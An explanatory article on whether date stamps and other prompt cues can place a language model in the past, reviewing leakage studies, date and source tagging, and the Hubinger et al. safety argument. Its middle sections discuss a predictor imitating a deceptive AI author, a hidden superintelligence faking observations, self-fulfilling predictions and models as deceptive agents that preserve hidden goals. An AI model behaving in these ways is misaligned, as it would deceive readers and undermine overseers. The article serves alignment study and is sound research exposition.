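# Date stamps and historical framing: can a prompt place a language model in the past?

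## Ways of telling a language model that it is in the past

A language model is a program that writes by estimating which piece of text is likely to come next, given the text so far. Researchers use the term conditioning for steering a model's output by choosing that earlier text. Conditioning can place a model in the past. For example, the prompt (the text that a user or developer supplies) may state that today is a day in 2005, or present a page from a 1913 book and ask for the next one. If the conditioning works, the answer contains only what somebody could have written at that time.

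Some AI safety researchers have proposed dating prompts to before advanced AI existed, so that the model predicts a world without it. Historians and social scientists hope to experiment on the written culture of a period. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, give the example of the New Woman novel, which may have changed attitudes to marriage in the early twentieth century. Documents alone cannot show how much these novels changed attitudes, but comparing models that had and had not absorbed them might help. Forecasters and people who test trading rules want to test predictions on past events. Someone who fits an ordinary statistical model to share prices from 1960 to 2010 can test it fairly on the years 2010 to 2015, but a language model's training text may already include those later prices, as *Can Prompts Rewind Time for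 LLMs?* (2025) points out. If a prompt could make the model disregard them, forecasters could test it on decades of past events instead of waiting years for new ones.

### Where a model's knowledge comes from and where it stops

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. OpenAI used trillions of tokens for its gpt-oss models. At each position *t*, the model gives every possible next token a probability p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to lower the loss, which is the average of −log p for the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, −log p is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Any clue in the earlier text that narrows the possibilities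 therefore lowers the loss.

Dates are clues that help a language model predict text. In an example from *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), the next word after "In 1960 there" is very probably "was", while after "In 2040 there" it is more likely to be "will". Similarly, a newspaper page from 1913 never reviews a television programme, and a model that learns this connection between date and content predicts the page better. This is the basic reason to expect a date in a prompt to affect what a model writes.

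A date in a prompt is weaker evidence of when the text was written than it seems. *Set the Clock* (2024) notes that most web text carries no explicit date, and much of the text that mentions 1913 was written much later, in textbooks, historical novels and film scripts. A prompt dated 1913 is compatible with all of these.

A base model, one fresh from pretraining, continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add four more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers then post-train it, usually on example conversations and after that with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that graders prefer. Anthropic (2026) describes the goal of this stage for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as an effective assistant whose behaviour fits a written statement of values. For a base model, "Today is May 15, 2005" is evidence about what kind of document it is continuing. After post-training,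 the same sentence also works as an instruction, so its effect depends partly on how the developers trained the model to follow instructions.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists both a training data cutoff, which covers the full range of the data, and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 these are January 2026 and August 2025. The gap presumably arises because people keep writing about an event for months or years, so the training data contain less about the period just before the cutoff. The older models that *Set the Clock* examined lagged further. They had cutoffs such as 2022 but mostly answered from earlier knowledge, such as that of 2019.

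A trained language model has no internal clock, so developers often write the date into the prompt. In OpenAI's format for the gpt-oss models, the system message (a block of standing information at the top of a conversation) gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 and, in the printed example, a current date of June 28, 2025. Because that date is after the cutoff, the model only has to allow for a year about which it has no text. A historical date before the cutoff sets a different and harder task, because the model has to leave out information it learned in training.

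### Five kinds of cue

The simplest cue is a date stamp, a date that the prompt gives as the current date or as the date of a document. For example, a prompt might read, "Today is May 15, 2005. What should a family look for in a new mobile phone?" The model has to work out from the date alone that its answer should leave out touchscreens and app stores.

A prompted cutoff explicitly instructs a model to answer as if it knew nothing after a given date, as in "Your memory ends on December 31, 2004. What should a family look for in a new mobile phone?" The prompts in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* use this wording about memory and add that the model must treat later facts as never learned, however obvious they seem. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) quotes a milder version, "Assume you are an AI with a knowledge cutoff of December 31, 2020". A date stamp and a prompted cutoff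 for the same day rule out the same facts. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as logically equivalent, although models respond to them differently.

A metadata frame describes the source of a document, such as its year, country, genre and the author's occupation. A short one might read: "The following question is based on a household manual that a retired nurse published in Boston in 1884. Answer as she would have." The term comes from *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 866 test questions on English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Its frames for factual questions are loose, such as "an American encyclopedia published in 1897". For questions on which opinions differ, the frames add the book's genre and something about the author.

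One of their questions is how central the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. The frame names a 1922 history by Baman Das Basu, a physician, nationalist and historian, and the authentic answer credits Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. A British government commission of 1882 had held that Macaulay's advocacy was decisive. Both answers belong to the period, so a model could not determine from a date stamp which one to give.

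A prompt can include a period excerpt, a passage of authentic old text for the model to continue or imitate. Underwood and colleagues told GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, that it would receive a passage from a book published in 1913, and instructed it to "Continue this passage in the same style, for at least 200 words". The passage was a paragraph on the cost of film and the projection of red and green images. In another version, the model received twenty examples instead of one. An excerpt can work without a date, since its vocabulary, sentence rhythm and the things its author thought worth explaining all point to an era.

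The remaining cue is a historical document format. A prompt may be an unfinished diary entry, such as "Tuesday, August 4, 1914. Up at six. The whole street is talking of", or it may ask for an encyclopedia entry or a newspaper column. *Chronologic* includes a question about the fate of the soul after death, and the answer should be one that could have appeared in *The Theosophical Forum* in 1903. Formats differ in how much they limit what the writer can know. A diarist cannot know what happens tomorrow, and a columnist knows little beyond last night's telegrams. An encyclopedia entry summarizes settled knowledge, so later knowledge can slip in more easily.

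These cues can be combined, as in the GPT-4o prompt above, which had both a year and an excerpt. None of them changes the model's parameters. The alternative is to train a model from scratch on old text only. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) lists several such models, including Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that its developers trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. The developers avoided transcribing the scanned pages with modern image-reading models, which can insert present-day facts into old text. A model trained only on old text cannot reveal information that the text did not contain, but someone has to pay to train it. Underwood and colleagues put the computing cost of a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914 at $1,440, and its prose was less coherent than GPT-4o's. People keep trying prompts because adding a sentence costs almost nothing.

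### What can succeed or fail

A prompt meant to place a model in the past can work in one respect and fail in another. Researchers have looked at the facts an answer states, any later knowledge that influences it without being stated, the answer's style and outlook, and the date the model appears to assume.

Leakage occurs when knowledge from after the date set in the prompt influences the model's answer. Suppose that Ana Duarte won the presidency of a small republic in November 2023, after trailing her rival by eight points in the June polls. A model with a knowledge cutoff in mid-2024 was trained on dozens of reports of her victory. A researcher gives it the prompt "Today is June 1, 2023. How likely is Duarte to win in November?" If the answer mentions her inauguration, the leakage is obvious.

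Now suppose the answer discusses the June polls, the economy and the country's record of late swings, and settles on 80 percent. Nothing in it dates from after June, but a careful observer with the same polls might have said 25 percent. The most likely reason for the difference is that the training data included the result. This is silent leakage, in which later knowledge affects the accuracy or slant of answers that mention nothing from after the date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between "surface compliance" and "implicit knowledge retention".

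Stated facts are the easier of the two to check. Ding and colleagues assign each fact *f* the date τ(*f*) on which it became verifiable, and allow it under a cutoff *t* only if τ(*f*) ≤ *t*. For a longer answer, the leakage rate is the share of claims that break this rule. If a description of Twitter as of May 2015 makes ten claims, and two of them concern Elon Musk's later purchase and the change of name to X, the rate is 20 percent. For a question about a single event, they count a leak whenever the answer matches the actual outcome, so a correct guess based only on information from before the cutoff also counts as a leak. The leakage rate for longer answers can be too low, because it misses later knowledge that influences an answer without appearing as a claim.

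A single forecast cannot prove silent leakage, because a good forecaster might have seen Duarte's comeback coming, so the evidence has to come from many forecasts. Li and colleagues use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. Duarte's victory gives the 80 percent forecast a score of 0.04 and the 25 percent forecast a score of 0.56. Li and colleagues compare scores under two conditions. In simulated ignorance, the answers are in the training data and the model is told to ignore them. In true ignorance, the questions resolved only after training ended. A model that had really set its later knowledge aside should do about equally well in both, provided that the two sets of questions are equally hard.

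A model can get every fact right and still get the style (vocabulary and syntax) or the outlook (what the writer takes for granted) wrong. It may, for example, produce a diary of 1870 in faultless Victorian prose whose author assumes that a married woman will want a career. *TimeCapsule* (2026) calls this "costume drama", a phrase borrowed from critics of historical fiction. Another kind of slip is a disclaimer such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which Underwood and colleagues found in GPT-4o's output. It withholds a later fact but reveals that the writer is looking back. *Chronologic* scores style and content separately. Small trained models estimate when a passage was written and whether a machine wrote it, while a larger model judges its content against authentic answers from the period.

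Van Adrichem and colleagues also measure the date that a model appears to assume for itself, in two ways. They ask it for the current year, and they feed it "In [year] there" for a run of years to find the first year at which "is", "are" and "will" together become more probable than "was" and "were". The two measures can disagree. With a system prompt stating that the year is 1988, a small model could name 1988 as the current year and still treat every year up to about 2020 as past.

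## The safety argument for dating a prompt before advanced AI

AI safety researchers have their own reason to want a date stamp that works. No AI system wrote anything in 1913, so a model that predicts text from 1913 is predicting human authors. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) set out this argument in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They hope to use language models for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. They look for human authors in several settings, including the past, which they have doubts about.

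### A prompt as evidence

The safety argument assumes that a language model is purely a predictor of text, with no aims of its own. On this view, the model is like a system that forecasts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training text, in which people write, some of their writing reaches the internet, and developers collect and filter part of that. To predict the text well, the model needs some internal picture of the world in front of the camera. It also has to estimate each text's date, because training text is not in date order.

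On this assumption, a prompt is evidence. The model estimates which states of the world would most probably have produced the prompt, then predicts what would follow. Evidence about later events is also evidence about earlier ones. If somebody digs up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday. The inference also depends on what the model knows. If a prompt reports that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model that knows little about him might infer that he went home to his family. A model that knows he grew up there would need another explanation, such as an earthquake.

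A prompt can condition a language model only on text that its data collection could have recorded, not directly on a fact about the world. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional. Someone who heads a prompt "Boston, March 3, 1913" conditions the model on a text with that heading, not on the year being 1913. The model still has to estimate who would write such a heading, and when.

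### Why the predicted author might be an AI system

Alignment research is their main example of a useful task. Someone could give a strong enough predictor the opening of an excellent research paper and have it write the rest. They tried this with a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. When the prompt was only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model replied that no single solution exists, as most articles with that title probably would. When they put "ARC Technical Report" (ARC is the Alignment Research Center) in front of the title, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution, because the prompt had only made it likely that the document would claim to have one.

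Asking for better work can change who the likely author is. An exceptionally strong game of chess was evidence of two exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 it was almost certainly evidence of a computer. As AI systems improve, excellent writing and research will also point to an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues saw an early sign of this when another version of GPT-3.5 wrote an article on the future of AI and ended it by saying that "an AI writer" had written it. When they asked for the author at the top of the article, the model gave the name Sophia, so its own prose may have raised its estimate that the author was an AI. OpenAI had already fine-tuned this version to follow instructions, which could also have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

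Suppose someone prompts a powerful predictive model for a full solution to alignment dated one year from now. Human researchers are very unlikely to finish that fast. It is also improbable that a deceptive AI system would publish a false solution to manipulate its readers, but the model's output depends on which of the two is more likely. If the deceptive system is the likelier author, the model will output its best guess at what that system would write. Even a rough guess could do harm, much as it would be unwise to trust a person trying hard to imitate such a system. This could happen even if the training data contains no text by a dangerous AI, as long as the model assigns some probability to such an author existing.

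This could make the method useless. Predicting future research is safe only when dangerous AI systems are unlikely to arise, and in that case the world was probably going to be safe anyway. Hubinger and colleagues therefore look for prompts that describe worlds where advanced AI is improbable. A prompt might report that a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, or that a nuclear war has set civilization back but left enough alignment researchers alive to keep working. These events only have to be plausible to the model and slow the development of AI.

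Such prompts become unsafe when the events they describe are too unlikely. Let *q* be the probability the model assigns to a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, already existing in secret. Let *p* be the probability of the prompted events in an ordinary history without one. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could fake any observation, so the prompt has a probability of about 1 if one exists. The faked explanation then has a weight of *q* and the ordinary one a weight of (1 − *q*) × *p*. Once *p* falls below about *q*, the faked explanation is more likely, however carefully the prompt describes a world without AI. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that no real system could anticipate every prompt and fake it exactly, so prompts somewhat less likely than this threshold would still be safe.

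### What a past date would change

An earlier date lowers *q*. A secret superintelligence is much less likely in 2015 than in a year when several companies are competing to build one, and in 1913 the probability is practically zero.

Hubinger and colleagues describe training a model only on text from before some date, then asking it only about the time between that date and the present. Nothing in the model's training data would contradict the prompt. However, leaving out all later text could make the model much weaker, and users could ask only a narrow range of questions. Talkie, a model trained on English published before 1930, is an extreme example of restricting training data this way.

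The alternative is to train on everything and set the prompt in the past, as a date stamp does. The prompt can then conflict with the model's knowledge. Their example is a prompt about a nuclear war in 2020, given to a model whose training data run to 2022 and show that no such war took place. The model might continue with an alternative history in which the war happened. It might also treat the text as fiction, or as a sign that deceptive AI systems had tampered with the past. They see "a fair amount of danger" in this approach unless people understand what a model does with such prompts.

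A prompt dated 1913 does not require an invented war, but nobody in 1913 could help with alignment research. Hubinger and colleagues are therefore interested in prompts that change one past event so that advanced AI never arrives, then have the model predict what human researchers wrote many years later. They consider this very promising if models generalize well enough, because people could draw on long periods of simulated research. They also foresee that training may bias a model too strongly towards events that really happened, which anticipates in theory what researchers now measure as leakage.

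Dating a prompt to the past might also prevent self-fulfilling predictions. If a model predicts a fall in the stock market, traders who read the prediction could sell and cause the fall. A model that took its own influence into account could choose the prediction that was easiest to make true, or push the world towards states that are easy to predict. Hubinger and colleagues note, for example, that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. A prediction about 1913 cannot change 1913, so the model would have no such incentive.

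The protection only works if the model represents itself as existing after the period it is predicting. Otherwise it might treat its predictions as able to affect that period. So "this letter is from 1913" is a safer prompt than "today is March 3, 1913", at least if the model applies the second date to itself. Most of the date stamps that researchers have tested give a current date, as the second prompt does.

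Even if a model's training data contains no later text, its own existence is evidence of what came later. The model's size, architecture and amount of training text all imply a history that led to large language models. A model that used this evidence might steer its predictions of every alternative past towards the invention of AI, which the prompt was meant to exclude. Similar AI systems in the predicted world could also cause trouble, because a model might treat their predictions as linked to its own. For these reasons, Hubinger and colleagues think the predicted world should probably contain no powerful AI.

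*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) takes a different approach to self-fulfilling predictions. It puts predictors in zero-sum competition, which gives them an incentive to answer honestly when people ask what would happen under a given condition. The method has worked in a toy environment, and the theory assumes that all the predictors have the same information. If the method carried over to real data, there would be less reason to have models predict the past, but it would not stop a model from predicting an AI author.

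Hubinger and colleagues also raise a problem that an earlier date does not help with. A model might give some probability to its training data coming from a simulation run by a hostile AI, which could change the simulated world at any moment. Anything a prompt describes, including the year 1913, could also be simulated. The researchers expect that solving this problem will require changes to training and better ways to inspect what a model has learned.

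### Counterfactual presents and real futures

They end up favouring a setting in which humans do complex work without AI, but do not choose between the present and the future. The future could contain better research but also more dangerous authors. The present has fewer dangerous authors, but a brilliant result that appears today is so surprising that a model may infer a strange explanation for it.

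They doubt that the models of the time predicted the future at all. A prompt dated 2040 seemed to produce what somebody in 2022 would write while pretending it was 2040. GPT-3.5, for instance, tended to use "today" for the real present even when instructed otherwise. When they asked a version of GPT-3.5 to judge whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic, it often rejected an article dated after 2022 but accepted the same article with an earlier date. The results were erratic, and an article might be rejected with the date 2050 but accepted with 2100.

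The model also accepted a report of Democratic success in the midterm elections dated to an odd-numbered year, when there are no midterms, and a report of snow in New York in July. This matters for past dates too, because a date stamp can only work if the model connects the date with what could have happened then. Hubinger and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from a model that is now several generations old. They removed a planned example in which a future date improved an answer, because further checks left them unsure the effect was real.

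### Tagging training text with its date and source

Hubinger and colleagues propose a change to training that would make dates more reliable as evidence. Developers would mark every training text with its date and URL. These would appear in random order between an opening and a closing marker, inserted at random points in the text. Hubinger and colleagues credit this version to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds.

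The tags would let a user state a document's date and source in a form the model had learned to rely on. A novelist can write "1913" at the head of a chapter, but the novel's tag would still give its year of publication. Because the tags would be placed at random positions, someone could also insert the opening marker after any passage, including one the model had just written, and see which date and source the model predicts. That would directly test whether a prompt had made the model treat the text as coming from the period the prompt names.

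Hubinger and colleagues propose the tags mainly for future dates, so that a model predicts a real 2030 post on a given site rather than a present-day parody that claims to come from 2030. The method would also suit past dates. They advise developers to commit publicly to using only genuine tags in training, so that the model has no reason to treat a tag as false. Users could then put false tags in prompts, as long as the model had learned to predict only its training data, not all similar text.

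A date tag is only evidence of when a text was written, and a capable model may have learned that people write prompts with invented tags. Some tags in the training data would also be wrong, because developers would have to estimate dates for web pages that have none. Each wrong estimate would train the model to rely on the tags a little less.

### How much a date stamp proves

Without tags, the model has to rely on the text. Bayes' rule shows how far a date stamp can shift the model's estimate of the date. The numbers that follow are invented.

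Suppose that 1 in 5 of the training texts headed 1913 was written entirely in that year. The other four might be a 1987 novel that opens with a letter, a biography that quotes one, a speech reprinted with a modern introduction, and a school exercise in which pupils write a diary for 1913. A predictor that sees only the date should therefore assign an 80 percent probability to a later author.

Now the user adds a period excerpt, and its wording is 50 times likelier in a genuine text than in the others. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 50:

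(1 × 50) : 4 = 50 : 4, which is a probability of 50/54, or about 93 percent.

Then a modern phrase slips in, such as "gender roles", and suppose that it is 100 times likelier in a modern text:

50 : (4 × 100) = 50 : 400, which is a probability of 50/450, or about 11 percent.

One slip cancels the excerpt's whole effect and leaves the model less likely to predict a 1913 author than it was with the date alone. The sum assumes the clues are independent, which is only roughly true of real text.

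The slip out of the past may come from the user. A request to continue a passage in the same style for at least 200 words is strong evidence of a modern exercise. The slip may also come from the model, because each word it writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next, so one anachronism should make others more likely. An excerpt also gives little evidence that it comes from an original rather than a reprint, since both contain the same words. The model might therefore follow an authentic paragraph with an editor's footnote.

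This kind of failure gives historians bad pastiche, but it brings back the original danger for the safety proposal. That is because the remaining 89 percent includes every later author, and AI systems wrote some recent stories set in 1913.

### What the proposal needs from a date stamp

Hubinger and colleagues do not give a test for date stamps, but their argument implies four requirements:

- The answer states no facts from after the date.
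- The answer contains no silent leakage. A forecast that draws on a known outcome does not come from a world in which nobody knew it.
- The model predicts a human author of the period. A modern AI system's careful imitation of a 1913 writer could meet the first two requirements and fail this one, which matters most for safety.
- The model keeps the abilities that made it worth asking.

Ding and colleagues measured leakage rates, which are relevant to the first requirement, and Li and colleagues compared simulated with true ignorance, which is relevant to the second. The third requirement is harder to check, because two very different authors can produce the same text.

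The last two requirements conflict, because a model that predicts only what some author would plausibly write cannot show skill that no such author had. Hubinger and colleagues put the limit at what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions over a period such as five years. Asking for more than that makes an AI author more probable. They suggest trying a series of less and less likely prompts, measuring the model's performance on each, and stopping when it no longer improves, since going further would add risk without benefit.

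Several of the experiments they ask for would test these requirements. One would compare increasingly unlikely prompts, starting with a large fall in production of AI processors, then the sudden melting of all AI systems, and finally "it is currently ancient Greece." The last prompt is odd by their own reasoning, because no ancient Greek wrote in English, so a predictor should treat the sentence as the start of a story or a game. Another experiment would add an event such as an earthquake in Taiwan to a model's prompts and check whether its other abilities suffer.

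They also suggest giving a model a passage from an electromagnetism textbook with the number of spatial dimensions changed to seven. The model might work out the physics of seven dimensions, switch to science fiction, or reproduce the real textbook and ignore the change. The last result would be equivalent to silent leakage, since the model would be continuing from memory and not from the prompt's description.

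For models trained on tagged text, they want to know how a tag changes the output, whether tags from reliable sources make answers more accurate, and whether later training on human feedback changes which tags the model predicts.

### Whether assistants are still predictors

The argument may not apply to the models most people use, which developers have post-trained as assistants. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training, may turn a model that predicts text into one that pursues high ratings from people. Such a model might obey a date stamp only as far as its training rewarded it for doing so. If RLHF produces agents with goals of their own, a safer prompt does not ensure that they will behave safely.

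Hubinger and colleagues raise this problem themselves. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that a model trained with RLHF is still a predictor, one that behaves as if a fixed condition such as "the following answer is helpful" preceded every prompt. They consider it plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail. Training might start from a predictor that simulates a helpful agent and strip away everything except the agent's goal-seeking core. Training might also settle on a simple goal if that is easier to encode in the model's parameters than a complicated condition.

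In favour of the hypothesis they cite a mathematical result by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues. It concerns training with a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the pretrained model's probabilities. Let π₀(*x*) be the probability that the pretrained model gives to a text *x*, let *r*(*x*) be the reward for that text, and let β be the strength of the penalty. Training that fully succeeds gives each text a probability proportional to

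π₀(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*) / β).

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the starting estimate and the reward as the evidence. If β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of a person's estimate of the probability that the text has some property, the trained model is the pretrained model conditioned on that property. With no penalty, the update becomes infinitely strong, and the trained model produces only the texts with the highest reward.

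Real training does not match the theory exactly. Developers often stop training early instead of adding an explicit penalty. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that this has a similar effect, but the proof does not cover it. They also point to mode collapse, in which a model settles on one successful way of answering and neglects others that are just as good, whereas the theory predicts no such narrowing.

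Even if the hypothesis is right, it is hard to know which condition a given reward has produced, because "This is a very helpful AI" and "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" would both earn high ratings. In both cases the author is an AI, and developers commonly train assistants to say that they are AI systems. A user who tells such an assistant that it is 1913 therefore combines two conditions that cannot both hold. The most likely result is an AI system's imitation of text from 1913, which fails the third requirement. Hubinger and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which a model that really predicted a human would tell users it was human. They suggest having the model predict a person pretending to be an AI, or using a second model to reword the answers.

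Base models, which have had no such training, fit the argument better, but Hubinger and colleagues do not assume that even these are predictors. A model could also predict well because it is an agent trying to minimize its training loss, or a deceptive agent that predicts well only so that training leaves its real goal unchanged. They think pretraining is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, for two reasons. Once a model has a good picture of the world, it needs to learn very little more to have the goal of predicting the next token, but a great deal more to have the goal of satisfying human preferences. Pretraining also rewards only the prediction of the next token, not any distant result. They acknowledge a gap in the first reason, because the model must also represent how people collected its training text, and a simple goal such as gaining power could be easier to encode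 than the details of that process.

They add that a pretrained model gains little from situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own place in the world, and that deception requires such knowledge. Jacob Pfau questioned the first claim in a comment on the Alignment Forum version (evhub, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023; evhub is Hubinger's username). Pfau expected situational awareness to become more useful for prediction as developers filter their training data more strictly. Hubinger replied that it does help in pretraining, but less than in reinforcement learning, where a model acts directly in the world.

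Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, are less confident about pretraining. They argue that a model trained to imitate human writing plausibly learns to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and that training on human feedback makes this worse. They therefore don't consider predicting an author safe merely because the author is human. They propose a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true instead of continuing documents. Its training data would record most texts as communication acts, such as "this person claimed this, in this place, on this date", and reserve plain factual statements for sources such as direct measurements and proofs. The model would then treat a 1913 author's goals and opinions as evidence to explain, without needing to write in that author's voice.

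The records of source and date that Bengio and colleagues propose resemble the tags that Hubinger and colleagues proposed, but they are not intended to place a model in the past. The design has not yet been built. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labeling step must achieve but give no algorithm for it. Any such algorithm would have to recognize, for example, that a letter dated 1913 comes from a novel published in 1987.

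## Whether models track dates: training experiments and internal measurements

A date stamp is useful only if the model has an estimate of the present date that a prompt can change. A model might store the years in which particular facts were true without estimating the present date, or it might have an estimate that a prompt cannot change. Researchers have investigated this by adding dates to training text, by fine-tuning models (training them further on a small set of examples) towards another year, and by examining activations, the numbers that a model computes while it processes text.

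### Training on text that carries a year

Grover, a 2019 model for generating and detecting fake news, was one forerunner of the tags that Hubinger and colleagues proposed in 2023. It wrote articles from separate fields for the website, date, authors and headline.

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, tested the effect of adding only the year to training text. Ordinary training data contain both old and new answers, such as two different teams for the basketball player LeBron James, and a model trained on both without dates may end up with low confidence in either. The researchers took T5, a Google model that fills in blanks, and trained it further to restore names and dates hidden in news articles from 2010 to 2018. They trained one version with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each input, and another on the same text without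 the prefix. They also trained nine separate models, one for each year.

The test had 50,310 fill-in-the-blank queries with answers that change over time. For "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for", the right answer is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. Answers were scored from 0 to 100 with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. On queries about 2010 to 2018, the year prefix raised the score from 28.1 to 29.6. The nine yearly models, which together have nine times as many parameters, reached 28.5. Larger models gained more from the prefix. Over the whole test, it added 2.1 points to a version with 11 billion parameters and nothing to one with 110 million.

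These gains are small, but the prefix did change some answers as intended. For the office Theresa May held in 2014, the model without dates answered prime minister, while the model with dates correctly answered home secretary. For Marissa Mayer's employer in 2011, the model with dates correctly answered Google instead of Yahoo. Both models had trained on news from when May was prime minister and Mayer ran Yahoo, so the prefix kept a later and more famous fact out of the answer. Most answers were still wrong, and the F1 score covers only the model's top-ranked answer, so it cannot show whether the later fact still had some influence.

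The prefix helps because only 3.9 percent of the sentences in the news data mention a year between 2010 and 2018. It gives the rest an approximate date. The date is approximate because it is the date of publication, and an article from 2014 may be about the First World War.

Dhingra and colleagues also set the prefix to years after 2018. None of the models could predict the facts that changed in 2019 and 2020. The model with dates did lose confidence faster in facts that had changed before, as it should. On 86 further queries about location, its uncertainty grew with the year for things that move often, such as the NBA All-Star Game, and stayed flat until 2022 for things that do not, such as the Space Needle. The model therefore seems to have learned something about the distance between years as well as a separate label for each one. The evidence is slight, because the researchers wrote these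 queries by hand and could not separate the model's lack of knowledge from the difficulty of the question.

Dates also reduced the training needed to update the model. When the researchers added news from 2019, the model with dates needed only 10,000 extra steps to match a full retraining of 300,000 steps, and it forgot almost nothing about earlier years. The model without dates improved on 2019 but got worse on 2010 to 2018. With a year on every example, a model can learn new facts without overwriting old ones.

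An appendix to *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) derives that a year tag helps a model's predictions much less when the training data are in date order than when they are shuffled. Suppose a company had one chief executive until 2014 and another afterwards, and each accounts for half the mentions in the data. If the data are shuffled, a model without dates can do no better than give each name a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69. A year tag could bring that loss close to zero. In date order, every article in a given stretch names the same person, so the model can predict the name without using the tag. A developer who wants a model to rely on date tags should therefore shuffle the data.

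*TiMoE* (2025) combines several component models, called experts, and uses a timestamp, entered separately from the prompt, to switch off the experts for later periods. Two versions scored about 3 percent higher on time-sensitive questions than ordinary models of similar size with the date in the prompt. They were especially good at avoiding outdated and irrelevant answers, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well switching off experts keeps later facts out. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) describes other designs, including one that trains a model to work out a document's date. This resembles Hubinger and colleagues' idea of having a model predict the tag for the text it is reading.

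### What source tags suggest about date tags

In 2025 several groups tested tags at a larger scale, but their tags gave a text's source instead of its date. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90 percent of pretraining. They left the tags out for the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way for 160 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained for 240 billion on ten standard tests. A model trained with tags until the end averaged 50.3 on untagged questions, against 55.7 for ordinary training.

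The tags also let users steer the model, even with web addresses that Gao and colleagues made up. On a test of common-sense questions, with no worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 60.9 percent after the address of a trivia site and 53.6 percent after that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. A user could presumably steer the model the same way with a date tag, even one for a document that never existed.

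In a further experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string, so that the tag showed only which documents came from the same site. Training sped up just as much, so the benefit apparently comes from grouping similar documents rather than from the tag's meaning. Broader groups helped less, with domain endings such as "org" giving only about half the gain. Grouping by year would put recipes, court rulings and football reports together, so date tags alone would probably speed up training less than site names do. A developer would need another reason to add them, such as control over the period of the output.

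Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several kinds of tag on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Full web addresses sped up training, while scores for educational quality and labels for topic and format did not. The model trained with web addresses performed as well after 60 billion tokens as the ordinary model did after 100 billion, but only when the test prompts included five worked examples. Without examples, its average score was 46.9, against 46.7 for the ordinary model. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' two-stage recipe, possibly because they used different data and a different test suite. They mention timestamps among the metadata that developers usually discard, but did not test them.

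Labels for topic and format still steered the output, even though they had not sped up training. Fan and colleagues then strengthened the effect of a tag by comparing the model's predictions with and without it. They score each possible next token *x* as

p(*x* | no tag) × (p(*x* | tag) / p(*x* | no tag))^γ,

where γ is the strength of the guidance. At γ = 0 the tag has no effect, at γ = 1 it has its normal effect, and a higher value exaggerates it. To take an invented example with dates, suppose the word "wireless" has a probability of 2 percent without a tag and 6 percent after a tag for 1913. With the researchers' usual setting of 1.5, its score is 0.02 × 3^1.5, or about 10 percent before rescaling. Words that the tag makes less likely would lose by the same rule.

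This could make a weak date tag produce text that fits the period more thoroughly. It would also move the output away from what the model estimates a 1913 author would write. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the adjusted numbers are no longer faithful probabilities. That might be acceptable for historical fiction, but the safety argument depends on the model giving its real estimate.

Tags can have a hidden drawback. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied it with artificial languages, where they knew which hidden rules had produced each sentence. Each sentence grew from a single symbol in five steps, and each step used one of two sets of rules, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The tag listed the choice of rules for one, three or all five steps. During training, half the sentences had a tag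 and the other half had blank markers in its place.

Higuchi and colleagues tested whether a model had identified the grammar of an untagged sentence by training linear probes on its activations. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of activations. After five symbols, probes on models that had seen tags for three or five steps did about as well as guessing, while probes on a model that had never seen tags did clearly better. After 50 or 100 symbols, the gap had mostly disappeared.

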